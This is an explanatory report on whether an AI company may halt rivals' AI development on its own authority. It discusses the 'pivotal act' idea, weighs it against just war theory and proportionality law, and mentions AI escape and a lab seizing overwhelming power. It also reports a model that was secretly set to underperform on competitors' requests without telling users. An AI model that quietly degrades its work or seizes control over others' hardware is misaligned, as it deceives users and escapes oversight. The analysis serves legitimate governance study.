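# Proportionality and least-restrictive-means limits on a company's act to halt AI development

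## What it would mean for a company to halt AI by its own act

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they depend on AI chips, which are specialized processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images on screens. To make a new model, a developer connects thousands of these chips in a data center and starts a training run, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model over weeks or months until its outputs fit a vast body of examples. Training can't happen without the chips, so anyone who wanted to stop a project from outside would look at the hardware early on.

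A party performs a halting act when it stops others' AI development without their agreement. A company that pauses its own work does not perform a halting act, and neither do companies that all agree to pause. A government might perform one by law. The disputed case is a company that stops other developers' work by its own decision.

A company might consider halting AI by its own act because restraining only itself would achieve little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which all the leading laboratories would gain if all held back, but any that held back alone would lose out. American laboratories fear, for instance, that slowing down by themselves would hand the lead to China. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covered a statement whose signatories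 included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools for coordinating do not exist yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that some staff have asked Washington for help with a slowdown plan. A developer that believes a rival's training run could end in catastrophe, and expects neither the rival nor any government to stop it in time, might consider stopping it directly.

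### The pivotal act

Writers on AI risk have discussed that idea for years as a "pivotal act". The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term began to circulate around 2020 and spread quickly after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021, and most people picked up its meaning from context.

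Many pivotal acts would not stop anyone from developing AI. Arbital's candidates include making humans much more intelligent, and running simulated human researchers at high speed so that they have time to think. But the list also includes an AI that would "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences". A parenthesis adds that in the nice case this would be temporary and cause only acceptable collateral damage, so the entry already shows a preference for limited intervention.

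MIRI (2017) included the idea in a broader account of how things might go well. In that account, humanity would first need to end the "acute risk period", during which somebody could at any moment build an AI that destroys everything. The most likely way to end it was for some project to build a "minimal aligned AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, and it is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend. "Minimal" refers to what the system can do, not to how far its use would intrude on other people. MIRI wanted the system to have only the ability needed to end the period, because extra ability makes alignment harder. MIRI also listed qualities the project should have, including good security, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, but the list does not include a mandate from anyone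 outside the project.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning or melting all the GPUs in the world, though he has been clear that he does not propose it. In 2022 he called it a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would take. He said he had deliberately picked an unrealistic example because every pivotal act he knew of was outside the range of things people were willing to discuss, and with this one he could honestly tell a shocked listener that nobody would really do it. The obstacle was technical, since swarms of tiny machines would have to search the whole planet for chips, and making an AI that could run such a search safely would be harder than it needed to be. He said he could see an easier act but did not describe it. Burning GPUs therefore stands in for a class of acts whose other members are mostly unspecified, which makes it hard to judge how intrusive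 the class is.

The argument for a large act to halt AI does not automatically justify a smaller, less intrusive one, because most of the promised benefit comes from the large act's size. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck that holds a few aces, which represent superintelligent AIs. A card that slows the dealing by one percent is not pivotal, because the aces will still be dealt. Yudkowsky similarly argued that there are no weak pivotal acts, because an act too weak to stop everyone leaves some other developer to cause the disaster months later. Shutting down one data center for a while seems to be such a weak act, unless the run inside it is the only one near the danger line.

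### Critch's objection, and the replies

The best-known criticism comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, set out an argument he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build AGI builds a safe one but other projects keep running, one of those will probably build an unsafe one.
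3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, with the amendment that "the world", not the group, allows the other projects to run, but denies that the third follows. The first two steps don't require one company to do all the work or make all the judgment calls. A company on its way to AGI will develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help bring in regulation.

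His other complaint is that the plan itself does harm, even if no one ever carries it out. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions will trust it less. As the team grows, members will begin to doubt newcomers' commitment to the plan, and if the team ever gets a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can intervene. Rivals will hear of the plan, through departing staff if nothing else, and will race harder because they fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety. Critch offers no example of a company that tried this, but his predictions are plausible accounts of how organizations behave. They apply most clearly to a long-standing plan against everyone, and less clearly to a company that faces one alarming training run without having planned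 anything.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, and he much prefers them to explosives or "brainwashing campaigns". But he doesn't think AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these tools. He suspects that well-intentioned people come to the idea mainly because disabling hardware is relatively gentle, and then end up giving the job to a laboratory.

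Many commenters shared Critch's dislike of unilateral action but thought he had missed the point. One replied that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which most organizations are not worried. Telling someone in that position that the problem belongs to the United Nations does not help if they cannot get the United Nations to care: "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, the third step of the argument rests on pessimism about institutions, not on a fallacy. In the LessWrong thread on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a commenter judged a unilateral act to be by far the easier problem, even after counting the costs Critch describes. Another asked what the successful team was supposed to do the next day, with every government on Earth now its enemy. Yudkowsky conceded in 2022 that he did not see how a laboratory would realistically get into this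 position, since he could not picture the owners of the big laboratories, or their local governments, knowingly going along with it.

A smaller exchange in the comments matters more for the question of authority. Critch had originally written of "legitimate global regulatory efforts". A commenter objected that "legitimate" conflates distinct complaints, such as that a medical test does not work and that the regulator has not approved it. Critch agreed, and changed the phrase to regulatory efforts "from a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is easier to check, since one can ask who consented. But it still does not explain why a regulator may shut down a developer without that developer's consent if a laboratory may not.

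Two months later, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposed an alternative in which several states and companies each carry out part of a protective change, so that no single actor imposes the safer condition on the world. He grants that the coordination would be very difficult. A long reply distinguished two meanings of "safer": less likely to cause a bad outcome, and less likely to be followed by one. A company that refuses to act unilaterally is safer in the first sense, but not in the second if someone else's AI then destroys the world. Extra procedure also slows careful projects the most. The disagreement depends largely on how much time there would be between the first AGI and a disaster, and on whether outsiders could be persuaded in that time.

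In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022), another alignment researcher, pointed out that many of Yudkowsky's examples have a laboratory gaining overwhelming force and then using it for a fairly limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same force would let the laboratory "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. This is a strong argument against any worldwide act. It is weaker against interfering with one data center, which might not take overwhelming force, though much would depend on what else the company could do with the ability it used.

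MIRI's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* has since put policy and communications ahead of research, with an international agreement among the major governments as one of the aims. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes gathering the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers and allowing their use only under international supervision. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this would involve force, but he wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", which a surprise shutdown by a competitor could hardly be.

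### Whether any laboratory has endorsed it

No leading AI laboratory seems to have publicly endorsed a halting act. In 2022, Critch had the impression from the research groups he talked to that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the pivotal act philosophy. Anthropic's later publications fit that impression. Dawn reported that in June 2026 the company wrote that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, with rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who oversees it. Public silence is weak evidence about what a company would consider in an emergency.

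The nearest real case is much milder. Also in June 2026, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with a restriction on helping others build competing frontier models. In *10th June 2026*, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. According to the card, the new measures "limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests because recent models can speed up their own development. Users would not be notified when this was happening. In reactions collected by Fortune (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for the research it was hindering in others. Anthropic quickly apologized and made the restriction visible, but kept it (Willison, 2026, *11th June 2026*).

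Anthropic was limiting its own product, for customers whose terms of service already ruled out that use. Nobody's chips stopped working, so this was not an act of halting AI. Disclosure addresses the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, which was about who was doing the restricting and what that company kept for itself. He was objecting to a much slighter interference than switching off a data center.

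### Three examples

The literature has no agreed example of a small halting act, so the rest of this report uses three invented examples. In the *site shutdown*, a company temporarily disables the chips at one data center during a training run it believes is dangerous. In the *worldwide shutdown*, a company disables all advanced AI chips once. In *standing control*, a company keeps a lasting power to decide who may use or make advanced AI chips. The three differ in four ways.

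| | Site shutdown | Worldwide shutdown | Standing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chips at one data center | All advanced AI chips | Everyone who wants to use or make such chips |
| Duration | Temporary | A single act, with effects that last until owners repair or replace the chips | Lasting |
| Reversibility | High, if the chips work normally afterwards | Depends on whether the chips survive | Low, unless the company gives up the power or loses it |
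| Reach of effects | The developer and anyone else who relies on the site | Everyone who relies on AI services | All present and future developers, even those the company never stops |

An act can be small on one scale and large on another. Switching off every AI chip on Earth for one minute would be brief but enormous in scope, while permanently wrecking a single laboratory would be narrow but irreversible. Calling an act "small" therefore means judging it on all four scales, and the site shutdown is the example most likely to count as small on every one.

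Four terms need defining first. *Justification* means the reasons that make an act right or permissible, whoever performs it. *Authority* is a particular agent's right to make a decision that binds or harms others, which the agent may lack even when the decision is a good one. A bystander may know for certain that a thief deserves six months in prison and still have no right to lock the thief up. *Proportionality* requires that the harm an act does is not excessive compared with the good it secures. *Necessity*, which lawyers often call the least restrictive means, requires that no less harmful act would achieve the aim. An act can meet either of the last two requirements and fail the other. The least harmful way to stop a training run might still do too much damage, and a shutdown that does little damage would be unnecessary if a phone call to the developer would have worked.

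If the company is right about the danger, the site shutdown has a fair chance of meeting both requirements, and a much better chance than the other two examples. Does it also need less authority than they do?

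## The argument that a smaller act needs less authority

Someone who thinks that it does could argue as follows:

1. The more an act takes from other people, the more authority it needs (the *scaling premise*).
2. A site shutdown takes little from other people (the *smallness premise*).
3. A company can meet whatever requirement of authority applies to so small an act (the *low-floor premise*).
4. So, if the shutdown is otherwise justified, the company may carry it out.

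People rarely state the argument this explicitly, but parts of it appear often. Critch, for instance, suspected that disabling hardware attracts well-intentioned people because it is relatively gentle.

The scaling premise is that the authority an act needs rises with the act's size. This is easy to accept. A traffic warden may fine a driver a small sum, while only a court may take the driver's house. But the premise does not establish how much authority the smallest act needs. A passer-by may not fine the driver at all, however small the sum. If even the smallest act needs more authority than any private company has, a company will lack the authority however small it makes the act. The argument therefore also needs the low-floor premise, that a small enough act needs no more authority than a company has, and this premise has the least obvious support.

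"Needs less authority" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a weaker grant of authority is enough. For example, a worldwide shutdown might need a treaty, while a shutdown at one site might need only a national regulator's permission. It could also mean that a small act needs no grant of authority from anyone. Or it could mean that both acts need the same authority but it is easier to obtain for the small one, because a government that would never approve a worldwide shutdown might approve a pause at one site.

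The claim that a smaller act needs less authority could mean that the act needs a weaker grant of authority, that permission for it is easier to get, or that it needs no grant at all. Only the third reading would allow a company to act on its own judgment without asking anyone, so the argument has to establish that one. On the first reading, the company still needs a grant from someone else, and its own expertise or safety policy is not one. On the second, it still has to get permission before it acts.

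### How much, and by whom

A critic can agree that the site shutdown is small and still deny that it needs less authority. On this view, proportionality limits how much an agent may do but does not determine who may do it.

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union gives the clearest legal statement of the separation. Under the principle of conferral, the Union may act only within the powers that the member states gave it in the treaties, and all other powers stay with the states. Proportionality governs how the Union uses the powers it has, so the content and form of its action must not go beyond what the treaties' objectives require. A measure in a field that the states had kept for themselves would be outside the Union's powers, however mild it was.

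The same article contains a third principle, subsidiarity, which limits the use of powers the Union already holds. Outside the fields reserved to the Union, it may act only so far as the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better. The member states' failure to achieve an aim does not give the Union a new power to pursue it. Subsidiarity may seem more helpful to a company than the other two principles, because the company could plead that nobody else will stop the training run in time, but that plea would not give the company an authority it lacked.

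The analogy is limited because the Union has only the powers its treaties confer, whereas private parties may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. Article 5 is good evidence that whether a body has a power and whether it uses that power proportionately can be separate questions, but weaker evidence that every agent needs a conferred power. Human rights law similarly requires an interference to have a legal basis and to be proportionate.

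The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes how any power, including a company's, is used from who has the right to use it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects and options when they cannot do the same to you. Those who exercise it must justify their aims ("what"), their methods ("how") and their right to exercise it at all ("who"). Lazar puts keeping power to the minimum under "how", along with following rules that people know in advance and being open to challenge afterwards. A shutdown that went no further than necessary would meet part of the "how" standard, but it would not establish the company's right to impose it. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that this right matters because, if the people exercising power lack authority, "we cannot be collectively self-determining".

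Lazar also denies that competence confers authority. Someone who uses power wisely and for good ends may have a strong claim to authority, but the wider political community still has to license it. A company that was right about the danger and acted carefully would still need that license.

Yet Lazar partly supports the scaling premise. He allows that the "how" and "who" standards can be very permissive when the stakes are low, and thinks they bind states most tightly because states govern and a great deal depends on what they do. Whether this helps the company depends on which stakes count. A company that believes a training run might kill everyone can hardly call the decision to stop it low-stakes. It could reply that the authority an act needs depends on what the act takes from people, not on what it saves them from, and that the shutdown deprives them of a few weeks of computing. This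 reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the shutdown also takes away the developer's say, and any responsible regulator's, in whether the run continues, however many chips the site holds.

Judging each act separately can also understate a company's power. Lazar points out that modest effects on individuals can add up to great power when one party controls them all. A social media platform's decision to promote one person's post matters little, but its decisions about everyone's posts can change public debate. Similarly, a company that can shut down one site may well be able to shut down others.

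In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar asks on what basis AI laboratories should consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. The question applies both to a laboratory that wants to halt another's work and to the developer it wants to stop. The laboratory can't treat its position at the frontier as a mandate to police the others, though the developer also has no mandate to put everyone at risk.

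A debate about border controls provides a different kind of support for the scaling premise. Arash Abizadeh argued that these controls coerce would-be immigrants and invade their autonomy, which entitles them to take part in the democratic institutions that impose the controls. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that prevention is not the same as coercion. On his view, preventing someone from doing one thing may restrict their freedom, but it need not undermine their autonomy and does not entitle them to a vote. Disabling chips looks like prevention, since the developer loses one option and nobody orders it to do anything.

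But Miller's distinction concerns the kind of interference, not its size, and a worldwide shutdown is also prevention. If prevention excuses the company from consulting the people it stops, it does so at every scale. Standing control may be an exception, because the company would then be setting terms for others to obey. Also, a state at its border controls entry to its own territory, while the company would be interfering with work in someone else's building.

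### Force without an authorized agent

The strongest support for the argument comes from the ethics of war. Traditional just war theory requires legitimate authority, which in practice has usually meant that only states may go to war. Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and Helen Frowe reject this requirement. Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, calls their approach "reductivist" because they hold that the moral principles for violence between private individuals also determine the morality of war.

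Reductivists typically justify force in two ways. A person who contributes to a threat of serious unjust harm can become *liable*, which means losing the usual right against necessary and proportionate defensive harm. People who are not liable keep their rights, but a defender may override those rights as the *lesser evil* if there is no other way to prevent much greater harm to others. As reductivists usually understand these principles, any capable agent with suitable motives may act on them.

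In *Just War*, McMahan imagines Canadians invading the United States to conquer it. They cut off all communication from the federal government to the citizens, so nobody can properly authorize a war, but the militias of Montana fight a long, coordinated campaign. McMahan thinks the militias' war would "clearly be just" even though it would fail the authority requirement.

The company could use this reasoning. A developer whose training run threatens everyone might be liable to have its chips switched off, and the losses to other customers at the site might be justified as the lesser evil. If the militias need no authorization to fight a war, the company would seem to need none to switch off a data center for two weeks.

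Reductivists, however, hold that justified defense needs no authority, whatever its size. On their view, a company could also carry out the worldwide shutdown if that were necessary and proportionate. Size still matters to them, but only because a larger act does more harm and is harder to justify. A reductivist defense of a small act therefore doesn't rely on the scaling or smallness premises, and anyone who makes it accepts a broader permission for companies to act than they may have wanted.

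The Montana case is also unusually favorable to acting without authorization. The invasion is visible to everyone, the militias defend their own country, and their government is out of contact. The company would be acting on a forecast about a training run, probably while it could still reach courts and officials. McMahan himself thinks institutional constraints on the resort to war are important in practice, so one can deny that authority is a strict moral condition and still want laws that require it. He adds that humanitarian intervention can be objectionable because the people it is meant to help fear that the intervener will exploit its position. A company would have trouble calming that fear if it gained ground on a rival every day the rival's chips were off.

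Other philosophers disagree about what would follow if everyone dropped the authority requirement. Braun defends Thomas Aquinas's view that only those responsible for the common good of a political community may wage war, and objects that an individual right to do so conflicts with the just war tradition's concern for restraint. Steinhoff thinks the requirement is redundant, and answers such worries by arguing that wars without higher authorization need not lead to chaos and that the fear rests on confused reasoning. Part of this disagreement is empirical, and neither philosopher can settle that part by argument. For AI companies, Critch's prediction that rivals would race harder once they heard of such plans is at least some reason to side with Braun.

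### Whose consent counts

Parry finds the reductivists' focus on individual rights appealing, but thinks they dismiss authority too quickly. He distinguishes two roles that legitimate authority could have. Under the *restrictive* criterion, a war fought without it is unjustified, even if the war meets every other condition. Under the *permissive* criterion, people who fight for a body that has authority gain extra permissions to cause harm. Reductivists reject the restrictive criterion because they think liability and lesser evil are enough to justify force, and the permissive one because they think nothing else can justify it. The company's critics need some version of the restrictive criterion, which Parry defends by starting with a private quarrel.

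Suppose Angela unjustly attacks Vicky. Rachel could stop her, but Vicky, who is thinking clearly, refuses Rachel's help. It seems wrong for Rachel to step in anyway. Angela's liability is a potential justification for harming her, but Rachel lacks the standing to act on it, because Vicky's interests are at stake and Vicky gets to decide whether others defend them. Parry calls this the *consent requirement*: a defender needs the agreement of the people defended, or at least must not act against their open refusal. Critics of the company can use this requirement even if they accept reductivism, since it makes a difference who acts even when nobody involved is a state.

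The company, though, would be defending everyone on Earth. Some people would welcome that, but others would refuse, perhaps because they doubt the danger or fear a world in which AI companies disable one another's hardware. Parry warns that the result of a vote can depend entirely on who gets to vote. His example is a vote on whether to cap players' salaries in professional football in the United Kingdom. Fans of the richest clubs would probably reject a cap, fans of all clubs together would probably accept it, and the British public as a whole might reject it.

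He thinks that in war, wrongdoers should have no say in whether others prevent their crimes, but bystanders whom the war would harm and the people who pay for it may deserve one. It is unclear how much weight each group should get. With a dangerous training run, even excluding wrongdoers is difficult. The developer's staff would die with everyone else if the run went wrong, so they are among the people the company claims to defend. Excluding them as wrongdoers also assumes that the run is dangerous, which they dispute.

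Another of Parry's examples helps the company a great deal. Kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group, and Rachel can rescue them all by shooting the kidnappers. Two of the victims want her to, but the other eight refuse because they are deeply committed to nonviolence. Parry thinks Rachel may clearly go ahead, because the eight can refuse defense only for themselves. On this reasoning one willing victim is enough, which would make the consent requirement trivial, since the company is certain to find one among eight billion people.

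Parry suggests three reasons why real wars may need broader consent than the kidnapping case. Wars often defend collective goods such as self-determination, over which a majority vote may be appropriate. They endanger the people they are supposed to help. And it is harder to justify harming bystanders for the sake of people who reject the benefit.

His points about risk and bystanders are probably the best support for the scaling premise, because they tie the need for consent to the burdens an act places on innocent people. A site shutdown burdens far fewer of them than a worldwide shutdown, which burdens nearly everyone. The point about collective goods fits the premise less well. If the good at stake is a society's ability to decide for itself how fast to develop AI, one shutdown at the most important site could override that decision as thoroughly as a thousand shutdowns elsewhere.

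A company may not have time to seek authority before it acts. Kevin Ip observes in *Legitimate Authority in Forceful Resistance and the Consent Requirement* that the conditions that lead people to resist injustice also tend to prevent them from getting a clear mandate from those they act for. A company with two days to stop a training run would face a similar difficulty. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for a company that has warned about such runs for years, since it could have sought a mandate in advance.

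The company might claim authority on the ground that it knows more than its rivals. Parry defends a limited form of the permissive criterion by drawing on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's account, one party has authority over another if the other would better comply with the reasons that already apply to it by following the first party's directives than by judging for itself. A company with unusually good safety researchers might say that this describes its relation to reckless rivals. But Raz's account explains when someone ought to obey an order, and a company that disables chips gives no order. Parry also thinks the conditions are so demanding that many generally legitimate states fail to meet them in much of what they do in war. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, takes up a further problem for the account, which is whether people must obey a legitimate authority when it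 makes a mistake. The company's own engineers might face that question if they thought the shutdown was an error.

### Benbaji's three parties

Yitzhak Benbaji gives a more structured account of legitimate authority, distinguishing the *actor*, who fights; the *beneficiary*, for whose sake the actor fights; and the *bearer*, who provides the resources. Yuan Yuan explains in *Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* that Benbaji posits three corresponding sorts of authority, which he calls Political Society Authority, Beneficiary Authority and Bearer Authority. According to Steinhoff, Benbaji gives the beneficiary and the bearer veto rights, for reasons to do with knowledge and probability, but accepts that one may override an authority that is "clearly mistaken".

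In a site shutdown, the company is the actor, and its shareholders are presumably among the bearers. The company could get their approval through a board vote. The beneficiaries are everyone whom the training run endangers, and their number depends on the size of the danger, not the size of the act. If a run at one site could kill everyone, everyone is a beneficiary of shutting down that site. Making the act smaller therefore leaves the beneficiaries' veto unchanged, which counts against the scaling premise.

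Under the exception for clear mistakes, governments' refusal might not bind the company if they were ignoring a danger that any informed person could see. But the company's evidence may be private, and experts often disagree about how dangerous a given system is, so the mistake might be clear only to the company.

Yuan doubts that Benbaji's three authorities are helpful. In Yuan's view, when South Korea consented to American intervention in the Korean War, it lifted a constraint against interfering in another state's affairs rather than exercising authority over the United States. This difference matters little to the company, since the constraint remains until somebody lifts it. Yuan proposes that legitimate authority matters for *public* wars, which defend public rights such as a people's self-government or use public means such as taxes and conscription. People who defend their private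 rights with their private means do not need legitimate authority.

That is the most favorable result for the company outside reductivism. A company that spends its own money to protect people's lives seems to be defending private rights, though Yuan had in mind people defending their own rights, not a firm acting for strangers. If the company says instead that it is protecting humanity's ability to govern its own future, it is defending something much more like a public right. Either way, the result depends on whether the right is public or private, not on the size of the act.

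### Acting without the authority one needs

Some philosophers who take authority seriously allow an agent to act without it in extreme cases. Lazar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *War*, treats only necessity and proportionality as strict conditions. On this view, fighting without authorization is a further wrong that the good achieved by the war must outweigh. Authorization can also give a government reasons to fight that it would otherwise lack. A government may defend its citizens' interest in self-determination only if they have authorized it to, since otherwise it would violate the interest it claims to protect. Yuan similarly thinks that weighty considerations may override the requirement of legitimate authority under extremely unfavorable conditions.

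A smaller act would be easier to justify here, because the good would have less harm to outweigh. But the conclusion becomes that the company was right to act even though it lacked authority, so it must still answer for the act and perhaps pay compensation. A company that thinks it needed no authority has less reason to submit to anyone's judgment afterwards.

The authority an act needs also depends on whether some institution already has a claim to decide. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011) introduces the idea of *exclusive legitimacy*. If an institution has it in some area, everyone else must get that institution's authorization before acting there. The article's example of an institution that lacks it is the UN Security Council, which is arguably legitimate but too defective to have exclusive legitimacy over forceful intervention. Probably no institution has it over dangerous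 training runs worldwide. A functioning state has a much better claim to it over a data center on its own soil, and the site shutdown, unlike the worldwide one, happens in a single country.

### What would count for or against each premise

The scaling premise, that larger acts need more authority, would gain support if public law required explicit legislation for large decisions and left minor ones to officials, or if a single air strike needed a weaker mandate than a war. Such evidence is limited because it mostly compares acts by bodies that already hold some public power. It could confirm that *A*(*s*), the authority needed for an act of size *s*, rises with *s*, but it would not establish how much authority a private company needs for even the smallest act.

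Whether the act is small, as the argument assumes, is largely a question of fact. It depends on who else uses the data center, whether the chips work normally afterwards, and whether the danger would end after one shutdown or require repeated ones.

The most useful evidence that a small act needs little authority is that the law already lets private people do some things to others without permission, such as breaking down a neighbor's door to put out a fire. The requirement in human rights law that any interference with a right have a legal basis counts against this premise. It would also count against the premise if only the company could check whether the danger was real and whether a milder act would have been enough.

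## The proportionality test in human rights law

Courts that apply human rights law often deal with interferences that are mild and well meant, and strike some of them down anyway. Their method is therefore a good check on the low-floor premise, the claim that a company can meet whatever authority a small act needs. Most rights are not absolute. A state may limit them, and judges decide whether a particular limit is acceptable by asking questions in a set order. Lurie (2020), in *Proportionality and the Right to Equality*, gives two preliminary requirements and then three tests:

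1. *Legal basis*: does a law authorize the interference?
2. *Legitimate aim*: does the interference serve a proper purpose?
3. *Suitability*: does it help to achieve that purpose?
4. *Necessity*: would a less intrusive measure have achieved it too?
5. *Balancing*: do the benefits justify the harm to the right?

A court asks these questions once it has found that the measure limits somebody's right. The measure has to pass all five, so if it has no legal basis, the court need not ask how small it was. So far, this report has used "proportionality" to mean balancing. Lawyers call balancing "proportionality in the narrow sense" and use "proportionality" alone for the whole sequence.

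### Origins in police law

The test began as a limit on the police in eighteenth-century Prussia, where "police" meant almost everything the state did to promote safety, morals and welfare. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces it to jurists such as Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who taught the crown prince that the state may demand a sacrifice from an individual only for a weightier good, and that freedom should prevail unless the good is clearly weightier. Svarez also drafted the Prussian legal code of 1794, which made it the job of the police to take "the necessary measures" to keep public peace, security and order.

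Nearly a century later, Prussia's Higher Administrative Court began using the word "necessary" to overturn police orders. In one case from 1886, the police had told a landowner to remove a post from the edge of his property for public safety. The court ruled that they could require him only to light it after dark. In another, the police had closed a shop because its owner distributed brandy without a license. The court ruled that they should have stopped him from distributing brandy and left the shop open.

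The police lost both cases, but nobody disputed that preventing accidents and enforcing licenses were their job. The code had already given them the power, and the court limited how they used it. This history supports the view that proportionality limits existing powers rather than creating new ones. It is not decisive, though, because a principle's role can change over time.

Balancing became a separate requirement much later. The jurist Rupprecht Krauss argued in 1953 that if necessity were the only limit, a negligible public interest could justify a severe infringement. A court in Jena had come close to that result in 1929, when it refused to weigh the interests at stake in the case of a hunter who had shot and wounded a fleeing trespasser. It held the shooting permissible because the hunter had no milder way to stop the man. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first separated necessity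 from balancing in 1958, in a case about a Bavarian law that restricted the opening of new pharmacies.

The best-known statement of the test in English comes from *R v Oakes*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1986. As The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Oakes Case (R v. Oakes)* explains, prosecutors charged David Oakes with possessing drugs for trafficking, under a statute that presumed anyone who possessed a drug intended to traffic in it. The court held that this rule unjustifiably limited the presumption of innocence. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* summarizes the resulting test. The goal must be "pressing and substantial", the limit must have a rational connection to it and impair the right no more than is reasonably necessary, and the good effects must outweigh the bad ones. Whoever defends the limit must prove all of this. The test applies only if the limit is "prescribed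 by law", which section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms requires separately.

European law has the same condition. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states may limit privacy, religion, expression and assembly only if the limit has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2025) follows this order in its chapter on secret surveillance, covering the interference, then its lawfulness, then its aim. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that any limit on any Charter right be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate.

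De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, argues that judges like the test but apply it far more loosely than professors describe it. The treaties and constitutions explicitly require a legal basis, however, so that requirement doesn't depend on the professors' account of the test.

### What counts as a legal basis

A legal basis need not be a statute. *Legality in the Case Law of the European Court of Human Rights* (International Law Blog, 2014) describes the court's own concept of "law" as depending on substance and on the quality of the rule. In a paragraph catalogued as *Case 360_30*, the court said that people must be able to find the rule and foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of their actions. The rule must also make clear when and on what conditions public authorities may interfere.

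In Canada, a limit on a right can be "prescribed by law" through a statute, a regulation or judge-made law. A government policy can also qualify, but only if the body that wrote it had authority to do so and the policy is binding, general, precise and accessible. Internal guidelines for officials do not qualify. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that government actions without statutory authorization are not "prescribed by law". Since 2012 it has used a more flexible method to review officials' discretionary decisions, but that discretion still has a legal source.

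### The site shutdown, stage by stage

The site shutdown would count as an interference, because the developer would lose the use of its property and go two weeks without computing power. Courts set the threshold low. The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis complains in *Total Freedom* that even feeding pigeons in a public square can raise a human rights issue for Germany's constitutional court.

The shutdown then fails because it has no legal basis. No law empowers an AI company to disable another developer's chips, and criminal laws against tampering with other people's computers generally forbid it. A published safety policy describing when the company would step in would not provide that basis, because it would resemble the internal guidelines that Canadian courts reject, and nobody authorized the company to write rules for its competitors. A one-hour shutdown would fail at this point for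 the same reason as standing control over the world's chips.

If a legislature had passed the missing law, saving lives would plainly be a legitimate aim, but how the law worded that aim would matter. The German jurist Peter Lerche pointed out in 1961 that any measure can look necessary if its purpose is broad enough. Standing control may look necessary if the aim is "to prevent human extinction", but "to stop this run until somebody has examined it" supports much less. Canadian courts also want the objective to be specific.

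The company's interest in its rival's failure also complicates the test. In the pharmacy case, the German court saw a danger that the restriction's real purpose was to protect existing pharmacies from competition. It ruled that less restrictive alternatives existed, without accusing the legislature of this motive. Petersen and Chatziathanasiou (2021), in *Balancing Competences?*, report that the suspicion was nevertheless central to the judges' deliberations. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, thinks motives are irrelevant because what matters is whether good reasons support the measure. Even on his view, a company that stopped a rival's run while continuing a similar one of its own would struggle to show good reasons for the difference.

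Suitability is easy to satisfy. Canadian governments need only show that it is "reasonable to suppose" that a limit may further its goal. They may rely on reason and logic where scientific proof is unavailable, which would help a company whose evidence is a forecast about something that has never happened. Necessity is more demanding because the company would have to explain why a warning to the developer or an urgent application to a court would not have been enough.

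### How judges balance

The outcome of balancing is harder to predict. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, describes a 2003 Israeli law that, for national security reasons, barred Israeli citizens' spouses who lived in the Occupied Territories from entering Israel. Officials had previously examined each spouse individually. Barak, then president of Israel's Supreme Court, and four other justices thought the law failed at the balancing stage because the blanket ban's extra harm to human dignity was out of proportion to the extra security it gave over individual checks. Five other justices found the law proportionate. The eleventh thought it failed the necessity test but did not vote to strike it down, so it survived.

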